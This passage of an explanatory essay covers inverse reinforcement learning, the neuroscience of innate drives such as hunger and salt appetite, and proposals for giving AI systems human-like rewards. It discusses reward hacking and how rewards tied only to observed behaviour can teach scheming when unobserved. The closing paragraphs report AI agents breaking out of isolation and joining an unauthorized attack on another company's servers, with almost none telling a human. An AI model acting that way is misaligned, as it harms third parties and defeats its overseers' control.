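Under the stew rule, going to the kitchen and eating is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and going straight to bed is worth 5. Under the kitchen rule, the same choices are worth 7 + 0.9 × 0 = 7 and 3. Both values are lower by the garden's potential, 2, so Nora goes to the kitchen and eats under both rules.

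Yet the two rules describe different innate rewards. One rewards eating stew, while the other rewards arriving in the kitchen, and eating only avoids a penalty. The kitchen's potential of 10 is also the value that a learner following the stew rule would come to give the kitchen. So an observer who sees only Nora's settled behaviour can't tell an innate reward from a learned prediction of one, and neither can an observer who sees only recordings of dopamine neurons.

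### Changing the house or the discount rate

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much about an agent's rewards cannot be determined from its behaviour. They assume the agent usually picks better actions but sometimes picks worse ones, so how much better one action is than another can be inferred from how often the agent picks each. With *n* situations and *k* actions in each, there are n × k rewards to find. The frequencies in each situation must add up to 1, so only n × (k − 1) of them are independent. With 100 situations and 5 actions, that is 400 independent frequencies for 500 unknown rewards. The 100 missing numbers are the value function, which has one value for each situation. For any choice of these values, exactly one reward function fits both the values and the behaviour.

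Observing behaviour under the same rewards but a different discount rate can show which rule is right. Suppose Nora were much less patient, with γ = 0.4. Under the stew rule, the kitchen would be worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, less than the 5 for bed, so she would go to bed. Under the kitchen rule, the kitchen would be worth 7 and bed 3, so she would still go to the kitchen. Cao and colleagues prove that observing two agents with the same reward function is enough to determine it, up to an added constant, if their discount rates or surroundings differ in the right way. Specifically, no shaping for one agent, apart from constant shifts, can change the rewards in exactly the same way as some shaping for the other.

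Changing the surroundings doesn't always help identify a reward. The theorem assumes that a reward depends on the situation and the action but not on where the action leads. If the reward also depends on where Nora ends up, as in the table, shaping preserves the best behaviour in a house of any layout, so moving the kitchen wouldn't help us tell the two rules apart.

These conditions are hard to meet with people. They require two people with the same innate rewards and different, known discount rates, but even sisters may differ in their rewards. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that none of the standard methods tolerates a wrong discount rate or a wrong model of the effects of actions. People also don't seem to discount at a constant rate, since they often give extra weight to immediate outcomes. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement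 Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), even unlimited data from such agents may leave too much ambiguity about their rewards to work out how they should act under another kind of discounting.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) explains a different remedy, which economists use. If one already knows the reward for one action in every situation, the behaviour determines the rewards for all the other actions. For example, knowing that leaving the stew uneaten earns 0 would eliminate the kitchen rule. Economists studying when a bus company replaces its engines can look up the price of an engine. Nobody has a similar list of known rewards for people, though brain research might supply some of them.

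Other recent work also relies on extra assumptions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) handles rewards that vary over time by assuming, for instance, that they rarely change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) learns from imperfect agents, but a constant reward still fits their behaviour unless one adds constraints. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that in a fixed environment the reward is identifiable only up to shaping, and that behaviour gives no information about cases the agent never encounters.

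Inverse reinforcement learning can still be useful without identifying innate rewards. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is its largest published application, in which Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate which routes travellers prefer. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Recommending routes requires only a reward function that ranks them correctly. Someone looking for innate rewards would also need to know whether drivers choose a scenic road because they enjoy the scenery or because they have learned that such roads are quiet.

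### Separating goals from mistakes

So far we have assumed that the agent is fairly good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all the agent's biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

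Suppose Nora always chooses stew over lentils. At least three explanations fit:

| What she finds rewarding | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Stew more than lentils | She always picks the best option |
| Lentils more than stew | She always picks the worst option |
| Nothing | She takes stew whatever the rewards are |

A perfect maximiser of one reward function behaves exactly like a perfect minimiser of its negative. Watching Nora in more kitchens wouldn't help, because we can construct all three explanations for any behaviour, however much we observe.

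Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function, and argue that it fails here:

1. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the person's behaviour. So a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour.
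2. The absurd pairs are only slightly longer than that. For example, one can take the program for Nora's behaviour, give a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and add "pick the highest reward".
3. A realistic pair has to include more information, such as which of her choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Anchoring, for example, seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

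If the program for Nora's behaviour took a million bits, an absurd pair might take 1,000,100 and a realistic one 1,050,000. The usual simplicity rule halves a theory's initial probability for every extra bit, so the realistic pair would start with a negligible probability compared with the absurd one.

Step 3 is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it mainly by pointing out how much people disagree about what is rational. It could be wrong, because a real reward system helped to produce Nora's behaviour, and the shortest program for the behaviour might include a description of that system. Even then, the realistic pair would only be as simple as the absurd ones. Reversing both signs also takes very few extra bits, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether Nora loves stew or hates it.

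What would help is an assumption about how people go wrong. The most common is that they make random mistakes but choose better options more often:

P(a) is proportional to exp(βQ(a))

Here Q(a) is the expected total reward from action *a*, and β is a positive number that is larger for more reliable choosers. Because β is positive, the model rules out the perfect minimiser. If Nora picks stew 73 per cent of the time, stew must be better for her by about 1/β.

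However, many mistakes aren't random. Nora regularly eats crisps at midnight and regrets it. Under this rule, we would infer that she wants them. If we instead assume that people give too much weight to immediate rewards, we could also take into account that she doesn't buy crisps when she shops after lunch. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications. This can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrink as the model becomes more realistic.

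Even with a realistic model, researchers have to choose whether to treat the shopping or the midnight snack as the mistake, because the behaviour doesn't determine which it is. Armstrong and Mindermann call such choices *normative assumptions*. They think people must share many of them, since people often agree on when someone is being irrational.

This problem is worse for values than for innate rewards, because whether Nora values crisps may depend partly on what counts as a mistake. Researchers can test whether salt produces a primary reward by looking inside the brain, without having to decide what counts as a mistake.

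Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to show the benefit of inspecting an agent's reasoning. Alice has a strong hand and calls. She may want to win money, having judged from the cards that her opponent Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, having judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. She would call in either case, but someone who could inspect her reasoning would know what she wanted. They would first have to know what each part of that reasoning represents, which is also the main difficulty with brains.

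### Learned values hide the innate rewards

Even if someone solved all these problems and correctly inferred what Nora is pursuing at thirty-four, they wouldn't have a list of her innate rewards. Their list would include things she learned to value, such as the anniversary dinner and her son's happiness.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent already knows how rewarding its options are. Nora refused cocaine without ever having tried it, so she didn't know how rewarding it would be. An observer could correctly infer that she is averse to cocaine and then wrongly conclude that her aversion is innate. Any other innate reward she has never experienced could stay hidden in the same way.

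We should be able to learn more about people's preferences by watching them while they are still learning. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, give a simple example in which one button usually delivers an apple and another usually delivers a banana. If each button instead delivers either fruit half the time, we can't tell from an experienced user's choices which fruit they like. But a beginner who gets an apple and then presses the same button again probably likes apples.

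The same idea can separate rewards that differ only by shaping. Giles and Chan simulated an environment with four situations, three actions and four shaped versions of one reward function. Settled agents behaved identically under all four, so observing them could not show which version was the true one. After observing a fairly reliable learner for 500 rounds, the program identified the true version with near certainty. In Nora's case, a child following the kitchen rule would become keener on the kitchen after her first visit even if she hadn't eaten, while a child following the stew rule would become keener only after eating.

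The observer has to know that the agent is learning. When Giles and Chan's program treated a learning agent in a simulated grid as one whose behaviour had settled, it gave the true reward function a probability barely above the 4 per cent expected from guessing among the 25 possibilities. It tolerated smaller errors, such as a moderately wrong setting in the learning rule. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also infer rewards from how an agent's behaviour changes, the latter in simple simulated movement tasks.

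Babies would be much harder to study this way. Nobody knows their learning rule well enough to write it down, and an observer can't see everything that rewards them. If Steven Byrnes is right, for example, merely imagining approval can be rewarding. Some drives also don't appear until puberty, when a child already has many learned values. Early behaviour can suggest which innate rewards to look for, but confirming them will probably require evidence from the brain.

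### Hunger neurons

Hunger is probably the innate drive that neuroscientists understand best. *AgRP neurons*, named after a protein they release, are in the hypothalamus and become active when the body is short of energy. In 2011 Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson used light to activate them in well-fed mice, which began eating within minutes, without any training. Luquet and colleagues had found in 2005 that adult mice starve if they lose these neurons, although newborn mice can adapt to the loss.

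These experiments show that AgRP neurons make mice eat, but not how hunger trains behaviour. Betley and colleagues reported in 2015 that mice learned to avoid flavours and places they had experienced while the neurons were active. This suggests that hunger is unpleasant and that mice learn to do whatever reduces it. But the neurons become less active within seconds of a hungry mouse seeing or smelling food, which seems too early to reward eating. In 2016 Chen, Knight and colleagues found that activating the neurons made mice eat a lot later, even when the activation stopped before food arrived. They proposed that hunger works mainly by making food more rewarding.

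The two proposals correspond to different reward functions:

reward = hunger before − hunger after

reward = taste × hunger

Both may be partly right. Rats learn to like flavours that researchers pair with sugar delivered straight to the stomach, so taste can't be the whole explanation. So even for hunger, researchers have found the drive but haven't settled the exact reward function.

Researchers can't do these experiments on people, but rare mutations provide similar evidence. The hormone leptin, which fat cells release, normally reduces the activity of AgRP neurons. Children born unable to make leptin are constantly hungry. Farooqi and colleagues reported in 1999 that leptin injections greatly reduced the appetite of one such child.

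Stimulating the brain can also show where activity is rewarding. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to receive small electric currents in certain brain regions. But this didn't show what normally activates those regions, which could be either a learned cue or an innate reward. To identify an innate reward, researchers have to trace the signals reaching those regions back to cells that respond before any learning.

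### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) describes a way to separate an innate rule from past experience. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and a tube then delivered salt solution into a rat's mouth. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats found it disgusting. A second lever was followed by sugar and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

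The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies respond as if they were short of sodium, a state they had never been in. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt. The first time it came out, the rats went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They didn't become more interested in the other two levers. When they tasted the salt solution later that day, they mostly showed signs of pleasure.

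Simple temporal difference learning can't explain this. Suppose the rats had learned that the salt lever was worth −5, and the taste of salt was now worth 5. With a learning rate of 0.5, one taste would raise the lever's value to 0 and a second would raise it to 2.5. The rats wanted the lever before tasting anything. Their brains must have stored the information that the lever predicted salt, and combined it with the current state of the body:

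pull of the lever = strength of the salt prediction × present worth of salt

If the prediction has a strength of 0.9, the pull changes from 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5 to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 as soon as the body needs salt. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* uses the same general idea that the body's state changes the value of a learned cue. The result also fits Byrnes's short-term predictors, because a predictor could learn that salt is coming while innate circuits determine whether salt is good.

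These rats' innate response to very salty water depends on how much sodium their bodies have. They had never been short of sodium in ordinary laboratory life, so they couldn't have learned how to respond to salt in that state. For the same reason, someone who had watched them all their lives would have concluded that they innately dislike very salty water. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found a matching change in the brain. The taste of salt normally reduced the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its resting level, but after sodium depletion it raised their activity above the peak for sugar.

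Other rewards also depend on the state of the body. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives the examples of water when thirsty and coolness when hot. A list of innate rewards therefore has to include the bodily states that change them. Some of those states may be rare in people or unethical to produce.

Other experiments seem to contradict this one, as *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* discusses. In 1992 Bernard Balleine trained rats to press a lever for food when they weren't hungry. When they later became hungry, they pressed more only if they had already eaten that food while hungry. One difference is that these rats had to press the lever to get food, whereas the lever in the salt experiment only signalled salt. The body's state may immediately change how attractive a cue is, but affect deliberate actions only after further learning. If so, researchers could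 see an innate rule in how animals react to cues but miss it in their deliberate actions.

### What maps of the brain could add

Cell atlases, which classify neurons by their active genes, can suggest which drives to look for. A neuron with receptors for leptin may help control hunger, and one sensitive to aldosterone, a hormone that rises when the body lacks sodium, may help control salt appetite. Experiments are needed to confirm such guesses. For salt appetite, Jarvie and Palmiter showed in 2017 that activating a small group of aldosterone-sensitive neurons in the brainstem makes mice consume salt.

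A *connectome*, a map of the connections between neurons, could show what triggers a reward. In 2024, researchers published one for the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 139,000 neurons. Flies have about twenty types of dopamine neuron that connect to their main centre for learning about smells. Researchers can trace the connections into each type to find which senses might drive it, and so which experiences might be rewarding or punishing.

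This would be harder in mammals. The cells that produce teaching signals also receive input from the cortex, which carries learned information. Many neurons in the hypothalamus communicate partly through chemicals that spread to cells they don't connect to, which a map of connections doesn't show. An adult's connections reflect experience as well as genes. Comparing newborns with adults could help separate the two, but researchers would still have to activate and silence the cells, as Liu, Dulac and colleagues did with the neurons that track company in mice. They would then have to show that the same circuit exists in people and does the same job.

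### Panksepp's seven emotional systems

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp thought there was already enough evidence for a partial list. In *Affective Neuroscience* (1998) and later work, he proposed that all mammals inherit seven basic emotional systems, mostly below the cortex. He wrote their names in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words.

| System | What it does | How it feels, according to Panksepp |
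|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Drives exploration and the pursuit of resources | Good |
| LUST | Drives sexual behaviour | Good |
| CARE | Drives nurturing, especially of the young | Good |
| PLAY | Drives chasing and play-fighting | Good |
| FEAR | Produces freezing and flight | Bad |
| RAGE | Produces attack when an animal is restrained or frustrated | Bad |
| PANIC, later also GRIEF | Produces distress at separation from companions | Bad |

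Panksepp relied heavily on electrical stimulation of the brain. Stimulating corresponding places produced similar behaviour in different species, and animals would work to turn some of the currents on and others off. The cortex doesn't seem necessary for some of the systems he studied. For example, young rats still play-fight if researchers remove their cortex soon after birth. If most learned content is in the cortex, as Byrnes and others think, this is good evidence that the drive to play is innate.

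Some critics doubt that the brain has a separate system for each emotion. In the late 1960s, Elliot Valenstein and colleagues made rats eat by stimulating places in the hypothalamus. When they took away the food and kept stimulating the same places, many of the rats began to drink or gnaw wood. This is evidence against the idea that each place produces one drive. But an electrode activates many kinds of neighbouring cells at once, so there could still be separate circuits mixed together in the same place. Researchers can now use light to activate one type of cell at a time, as in the experiments on hunger.

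In 2007 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues argued that circuits for behaviour such as freezing or attacking don't correspond neatly to emotions such as fear and anger. Barrett thinks people use learned concepts to construct emotions from more basic feelings. Joseph LeDoux, who studies how animals learn about threats, accepts that animals have innate defensive circuits but doubts that these circuits alone produce the conscious feeling of fear. Neither objection rules out innate rewards, because a circuit can train an animal to avoid a place whether or not the circuit's activity amounts to fear.

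A bigger difficulty for recovering values is deciding how finely to divide the list. Gross and Canteras argued in 2012 that separate circuits handle fear of pain, of predators and of aggressive members of one's own species, so FEAR may be at least three systems. Panksepp also left out hunger, thirst and disgust because he classified them as bodily or sensory feelings, though they matter just as much for learning. Other researchers have proposed adding disgust and a drive for dominance.

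The names also leave out most of what a reward function has to specify. We can know that Nora has a CARE system without knowing whether a baby's face, cry or smell activates it, or how strong the reward is compared with food when she is hungry.

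## Predicting human values from innate rewards

A complete list of innate rewards wouldn't be enough to predict a person's values, because the same rewards can produce different values in different learners. Even if neuroscientists had finished the list, and knew exactly what activates Panksepp's CARE system, how strongly a baby's cry does so, and how hunger or tiredness changes the result, they couldn't predict the dinner Nora cooks at thirty-four from the rewards she was born with alone.

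### One reward function, two attachments

Imagine a learner that repeatedly chooses between A, which gives a reward of 1, and B, which gives a reward of 2. Its reward estimates for both start at 0, and each reward it receives moves the chosen option's estimate halfway towards that reward. The learner is *greedy*, meaning it always picks the option with the higher estimate, and it happens to try A first.

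A's estimate rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. B's stays at 0 because the learner never tries it. The learner therefore picks A for the rest of its life, although B is twice as rewarding. Anyone who knew only the rewards would probably have predicted that it would pick B.

Slightly different learners end up attached to B:

- A learner that happens to try B first stays with B.
- A learner that chooses at random one time in twenty has a 92 per cent chance of trying B within 100 choices. A single try raises B's estimate to 1, which A's estimate never quite reaches, so the learner switches.
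- A learner whose estimates both start at 5 finds A disappointing, and A's estimate drops to 3. It then tries B, and after a few more choices it settles there.

Subtracting the same amount from both rewards can also change the outcome. If we subtract 3, A gives −2 and B gives −1. The greedy learner tries A, and its estimate for A falls to −1. The untried B, still at 0, looks better, so the learner tries B and stays with it. The previous section described a proof that behaviour can, under the right conditions, reveal a reward function up to an added constant. That constant doesn't affect which option is better, but here it determines what the learner discovers. Knowing the reward function up to a constant can count as a complete answer in inverse reinforcement learning, but it may not be enough to predict what someone will come to value.

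People can get stuck like this too. In 2022 Emily Liquin and Alison Gopnik gave children and adults a task in which they learned nothing more about the things they avoided, so avoiding losses could keep them from learning the true rule. The children explored more than the adults and learned the rule better. A person who discovers B at five may stay attached to it for life, but might never have tried it if the first chance had come at forty.

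### What a forecast would need

The largest gap in our knowledge is the brain's learning algorithm. In his yearly review, *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2025) attributes human intelligence mainly to one fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and says nobody knows how it works. His December 2026 review, also titled *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), starts from the same view. Neuroscientists do understand some parts, such as dopamine's role in learning from errors. They know much less about how the cortex forms concepts, which affects what a reward ends up influencing.

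For example, suppose Nora's evenings with her grandfather produce a reward of 10, and her brain represents each evening with two features, "hot food" and "Grandpa". If the two always occur together, the learning rule for short-term predictors gives each a weight of 5. If her brain also has the feature "this kitchen", each of the three gets a weight of about 3.3, and she would value her grandfather alone less, even though her rewards are the same. Nobody can yet examine a child's brain and list the features it uses.

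The developmental timetable is better known. Researchers can say roughly when children become attached to particular people and when puberty begins, but they know less about what starts and ends such periods in people. A forecaster would need those details, because a drive that appears at thirteen acts on a person who already has habits and attachments. If B becomes rewarding only after the greedy learner has settled on A, the learner will never try B and so never learn that it is rewarding.

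Information about the body is probably the easiest of the requirements to meet. Physiologists can already measure many of the relevant hormones and nutrients, though a forecaster would also have to know how each one changes the rewards. A single bodily state can have several effects. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes describes how innate circuits in an undernourished animal produce the sensation of hunger and start rewarding the cortex for getting food, and also reduce fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain.

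A forecaster would also need a record of Nora's childhood and the culture around her, including small events that nobody wrote down. Better neuroscience wouldn't remove this practical obstacle. Twin studies suggest that it is serious, since about half of the variation in many values is associated with neither genes nor a shared home, though part of that half is measurement error.

Groups should be easier to predict than individuals. If a thousand greedy learners each choose their first option by tossing a coin, about 500 will end up preferring A and 500 B. We can confidently predict these totals without knowing which option a particular learner will prefer. Similarly, someone might predict that nearly all children with stable carers will become attached to them, or that a change in schooling will make a population more tolerant on average, long before anyone could predict what a particular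 person will choose for dinner.

The last requirement is to choose whose values to predict, Nora's or her sister's, and after how much reflection. A perfect simulation could show what Nora would think after a month or ten years of reading about slaughterhouses, but not which answer to treat as her values. Science isn't close to settling this and may never be, because the question is partly about what people ought to respect in one another.

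### A reward for thirst

If someone wanted to give human drives to an AI, it might seem enough to copy the rewards accurately. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, give a reason for doubt. They asked which reward function evolution should favour, and defined the *optimal reward function* as

r* = the reward function r that maximises the average of F(h)

Here h is the whole history of an agent that learns from r in some environment, and F(h) is its fitness, such as the number of offspring it leaves. The average is over all the environments the agent might encounter. The agent learns only from r, not from F.

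They tested this in a simulation of a six-by-six grid with internal walls. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, but the corners vary between environments. Eating stops an agent from being hungry for one time step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink the agent has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

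Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on whether the agent was hungry and thirsty, and let agents learn from each one for 75,000 steps. The obvious choice, a positive reward for not being hungry and 0 for everything else, did very badly. The best reward function was this one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

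The best agents therefore received less reward when thirsty, although relieving thirst did not directly increase fitness. While an agent was hungry, which was nearly always, thirst reduced its reward by an extra 0.04. Every reward function that outperformed the best purely fitness-based one penalized thirst, but the penalty had to be about the right size. When the reward for not being thirsty was too high, agents drank far more and had low fitness.

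The reward function reflected the fact that thirst interferes with eating, which was true in every environment. Each agent had to learn where the water was in its own environment. Human values may develop similarly, with the genome supplying rewards for food and company and each person learning the particulars, as Nora learned who her grandfather was.

The best reward also depends on how the agent learns. Singh and colleagues suspect that the obvious reward failed because it was never negative. The agents' estimates started very close to 0, so receiving 0 when hungry barely changed them and gave an agent little reason to try something else. Small negative rewards made untried actions look better, as they did for the greedy learner. An agent that started with high estimates, or explored more on its own, would presumably need them less.

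Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed the framework further to explain how evolutionary pressure shapes primary rewards. The same year, Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Lewis argued that a well-designed reward can compensate for a learner's limitations, such as being unable to plan far ahead.

Human drives might not produce human values in a different kind of mind. They evolved in a learner with a slow brain, a long childhood and a body that gets tired, living among others of about equal strength. A drive that produces loyalty in that learner might produce obsession or indifference in an AI that learns a thousand times faster. A penalty of the wrong size could ruin an agent even in a 36-square grid, so we shouldn't assume that an approximate copy of human compassion would work in a machine.

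Researchers could use the framework to search for rewards that make a particular AI behave well, starting from human drives. But F would then have to measure good behaviour, and such a measure is hard to write down. The search would also involve building many agents with bad rewards, which is harmless in a grid world but could be dangerous with capable systems.

### Starting from what mammals share

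A less ambitious approach would use innate drives to narrow down what people might value. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, proposed that affective neuroscience, Panksepp's name for the study of emotion in the brain, could be a foundation for describing human values. They wanted to separate an agent's ability to reason from the goals that guide it, and thought that what mammals share was a good place to look for those goals.

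*AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), a follow-up paper, divides human values into three components: mammalian values (roughly, innate drives), human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. An AI would start with this rough structure and refine it by using inverse reinforcement learning on observations of people. With a better starting point, it should need fewer observations. If there were 1,024 possible goal structures and each observation ruled out half of those remaining, the AI would need ten observations. If neuroscience had already reduced the possibilities to 16, it would need only four. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) suggests that a better starting point could also reduce the time needed to get strong guarantees about an AI's values.

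Knowing the innate rewards could do more than reduce the number of observations needed. Watching ordinary evenings in Nora's house would never distinguish the previous section's stew rule from its kitchen rule. Knowing that innate rewards respond to fat and salt but not to kitchens would settle the question immediately.

The proposal gives much less detail about how the three components combine. Mammalian drives include rage and, on some lists, dominance, so an AI that learned about these drives would still have to work out which ones people endorse. Most of what distinguishes Nora's values from a sheepdog's comes from the other two components, and dividing values into components doesn't let us predict them. Sarma and his colleagues present the division as one possible framing, which seems about right.

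### Two plans for a brain-like AI

Byrnes is interested in a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, one that would learn roughly as the cortex does. Its designers would have to write a reward function for it, and he worries that they won't know what to write. In 2022 he described two possible solutions, which he called *controlled AGI* and *social-instinct AGI*. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that could do more or less anything people can do.)

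In the controlled version, the designers choose what the AI wants. In a method Byrnes published in 2023, they let the AI learn a world model, show it material about something good, such as human flourishing, and record which parts of the model become active. They then adjust the AI so that it finds thoughts involving those parts attractive. This is much like Leo Gao's proposal for how a genome could use examples to find a learned concept, except that engineers could do the search themselves.

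A big advantage of the recipe is that it doesn't require predicting values from rewards. But as the AI continues to learn, its concept of flourishing may split into several concepts, or apply strangely to situations that nobody had thought of, and the recipe doesn't determine which version the AI should care about. Byrnes's 2025 review gives this as a main concern, along with the AI having a motivation unlike that of any agent that has ever existed.

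In the social-instinct version, designers would give the AI something like the innate drives behind human compassion and norm-following, and its values would then develop through learning. Byrnes has spent years working out what those drives are, and the 2024 edition of *My AGI safety research* describes his main project as "reverse-engineering human social instincts". He argues that this could work because people have such instincts, and at least a few people turn out wise and kind.

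One objection is that many people act cruelly even though their drives are probably close to normal. In an experiment Stanley Milgram published in 1963, an experimenter told 40 men to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks. Many of them protested and showed great distress, yet 26 continued to the maximum. The shocks were fake, and critics later argued that some participants suspected this. Even so, the history of war and slavery shows that people with ordinary social drives can be very cruel.

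Designers could respond by leaving out the worst drives. In Byrnes's account of compassion and spite, the reward is f × a × p, where f runs from enemy (−1) to friend (1), a is arousal and p is how pleased the other person seems. The designers could replace f with 0 whenever it is negative:

reward = max(f, 0) × a × p

Under the new rule, an enemy's unhappiness gives a reward of 0, instead of 0.4 as in the earlier example. The AI would never enjoy anyone's suffering, but it would be indifferent to its enemies' suffering, and that indifference could still lead to a good deal of cruelty. The designers could instead keep f above 0.2 for everyone. Nobody knows how either change would affect the rest of the AI's values. For example, people may learn part of their sense of justice from anger at those who mistreat others, and an AI without that anger might tolerate too much mistreatment.

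Another objection is that an AI would have no human body or upbringing. In Byrnes's account, people learn what pain is from their own bodies and use this concept to understand someone else's pain. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) studied twelve people born unable to feel pain and found that they could recognise it in other people's faces about as well as other people could, but tended to underestimate how much an injury hurt if they couldn't see or hear the victim react. An AI could therefore perhaps do without some human sensations, though these people had otherwise normal bodies and had grown up in human families.

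Designers could also simulate a body and a childhood. Twin studies suggest that the upbringing wouldn't have to be perfect, but the twins in those studies all grew up in homes with other people. Evidence from Romanian orphanages and Harlow's isolated monkeys is a better guide to what happens when an upbringing lacks something basic, and nobody knows what would be basic for an AI.

Byrnes's biggest concern about the social-instinct plan is that human instincts may have good effects only in an agent that thinks at human speed and lives in a human society where nobody is too powerful. This is related to the previous problem but harder to fix. The agent would need these conditions for as long as it ran, not just during its childhood. Nora needs other people's goodwill to keep her job and her friends. An AI that could easily defeat everyone wouldn't need their goodwill, so its wish for approval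 would have to keep it behaving well without that incentive.

Byrnes has come to see his two plans as points on a spectrum, and at the end of 2025 he thought the whole spectrum had severe, possibly unsolvable problems. When asked what would happen if someone built an AI with human-like social instincts, he said he didn't know yet.

### Rewards that can be cheated

People regularly get innate rewards without the things those rewards evolved for, as when they use contraception or put saccharin in their tea. A couple using contraception isn't making a mistake by their own standards, but an AI that did the equivalent with rewards its designers had chosen would defeat the designers' purpose. For instance, an AI rewarded whenever people smiled might find ways to make them smile that had nothing to do with their welfare.

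Turner would reply that a reward doesn't automatically become what a learner wants, so an AI might never look for such tricks. This is somewhat reassuring, but a learner that explores widely can find one by accident, and a learner that plans ahead can foresee that a trick would work.

Byrnes puts more weight on what the reward responds to. He calls a reward function *behaviourist* if it depends only on what an agent visibly does and what results, and he argues that such functions lead to scheming. Suppose a child gains 3 from stealing a biscuit and loses 5 if her father catches her. With a chance *q* of getting caught, stealing is worth

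3 − 5q

If q is 0.9, this is −1.5, and she leaves the biscuits alone. If q is 0.1, it is 2.5 and she steals them, so the punishment teaches her to steal when nobody is looking.

Now suppose she also imagines what her father would think of her, and the thought gives her a reward of −5. Stealing then has a total reward of −2, even in an empty house. If Byrnes is right that imagined approval and disapproval can trigger innate rewards, this is one way people become honest in private. An AI's reward function could similarly depend on what the AI is thinking.

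But people also learn to avoid such thoughts, as they do with sympathy. The child may tell herself that the biscuits were going stale. A reward that responds to thoughts gives the learner a reason to change its thoughts, and a very capable AI might be better at this than people are.

### Reward as evidence

Alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell have a different explanation of why people don't simply chase reward. *We Don't Know Our Own Values* (2024) starts from the observation that people can be wrong about what they value. Someone may spend years working towards a career and then find that she doesn't care about it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the brain treats its values as unknown and estimates them, using each reward as evidence.

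Suppose Nora joins a choir and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she values singing. She would find the first evening rewarding with probability 0.8 if she does and 0.2 if she doesn't. The evening is rewarding, so by the usual rule of probability her estimate becomes

0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If she knew that someone had given her a drug that makes everything feel wonderful, she would expect the evening to be rewarding either way, so both probabilities would be 1 and her estimate would stay at 0.5. This would explain why people can expect heroin to feel extremely good without concluding that they value it. They know the drug would produce the feeling regardless of what they value. A simple temporal difference learner would raise its estimate in both cases.

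The main difficulty is addiction, because people can become addicted to a drug even when they know it is producing the feeling. Wentworth and Lorell could reply that many addicts wish they didn't want the drug, so their estimate of their values may be intact while some simpler kind of learning controls what they do. This reply is plausible, but it means their account covers only part of human motivation.

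It is also unclear what the rewards are evidence of. Wentworth and Lorell compare values to a fictional character. People can be right or wrong about Harry Potter, and can learn more about him by reading on, although he doesn't exist. Similarly, the brain may model its rewards as if a stable set of values produced them, even if no such values exist outside the model.

If they are right, the forecaster also needs to know what people believe about their values before the evidence arrives. Nora's sister, who has always heard that she is unmusical, might start at 10 per cent. The same rewarding evening would raise her estimate only to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 0.31, and she might not go back. Culture and family presumably supply many of these starting beliefs, so a forecaster who knew all the innate rewards would still have to study what people hear about themselves as children.

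### A few wants and a large mind

Anthony Zador, who introduced the genomic bottleneck, thinks AI researchers should learn from how innate drives control a brain. His essay *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, October 2026) begins with an incident at OpenAI that July. About 1,200 AI agents were working on a cybersecurity test and were supposed to be isolated from each other. They broke out of their isolation and began to communicate, and roughly 700 of them, without being asked, joined a several-day attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face.

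One agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but resumed work when another urged it to continue. A few agents stopped, and almost none tried to tell a human. Zador concludes that they knew the attack was wrong and didn't care. He defines knowing and caring by their function. A system knows that an action is harmful if something inside it represents that fact, and it cares if the fact changes what it does.

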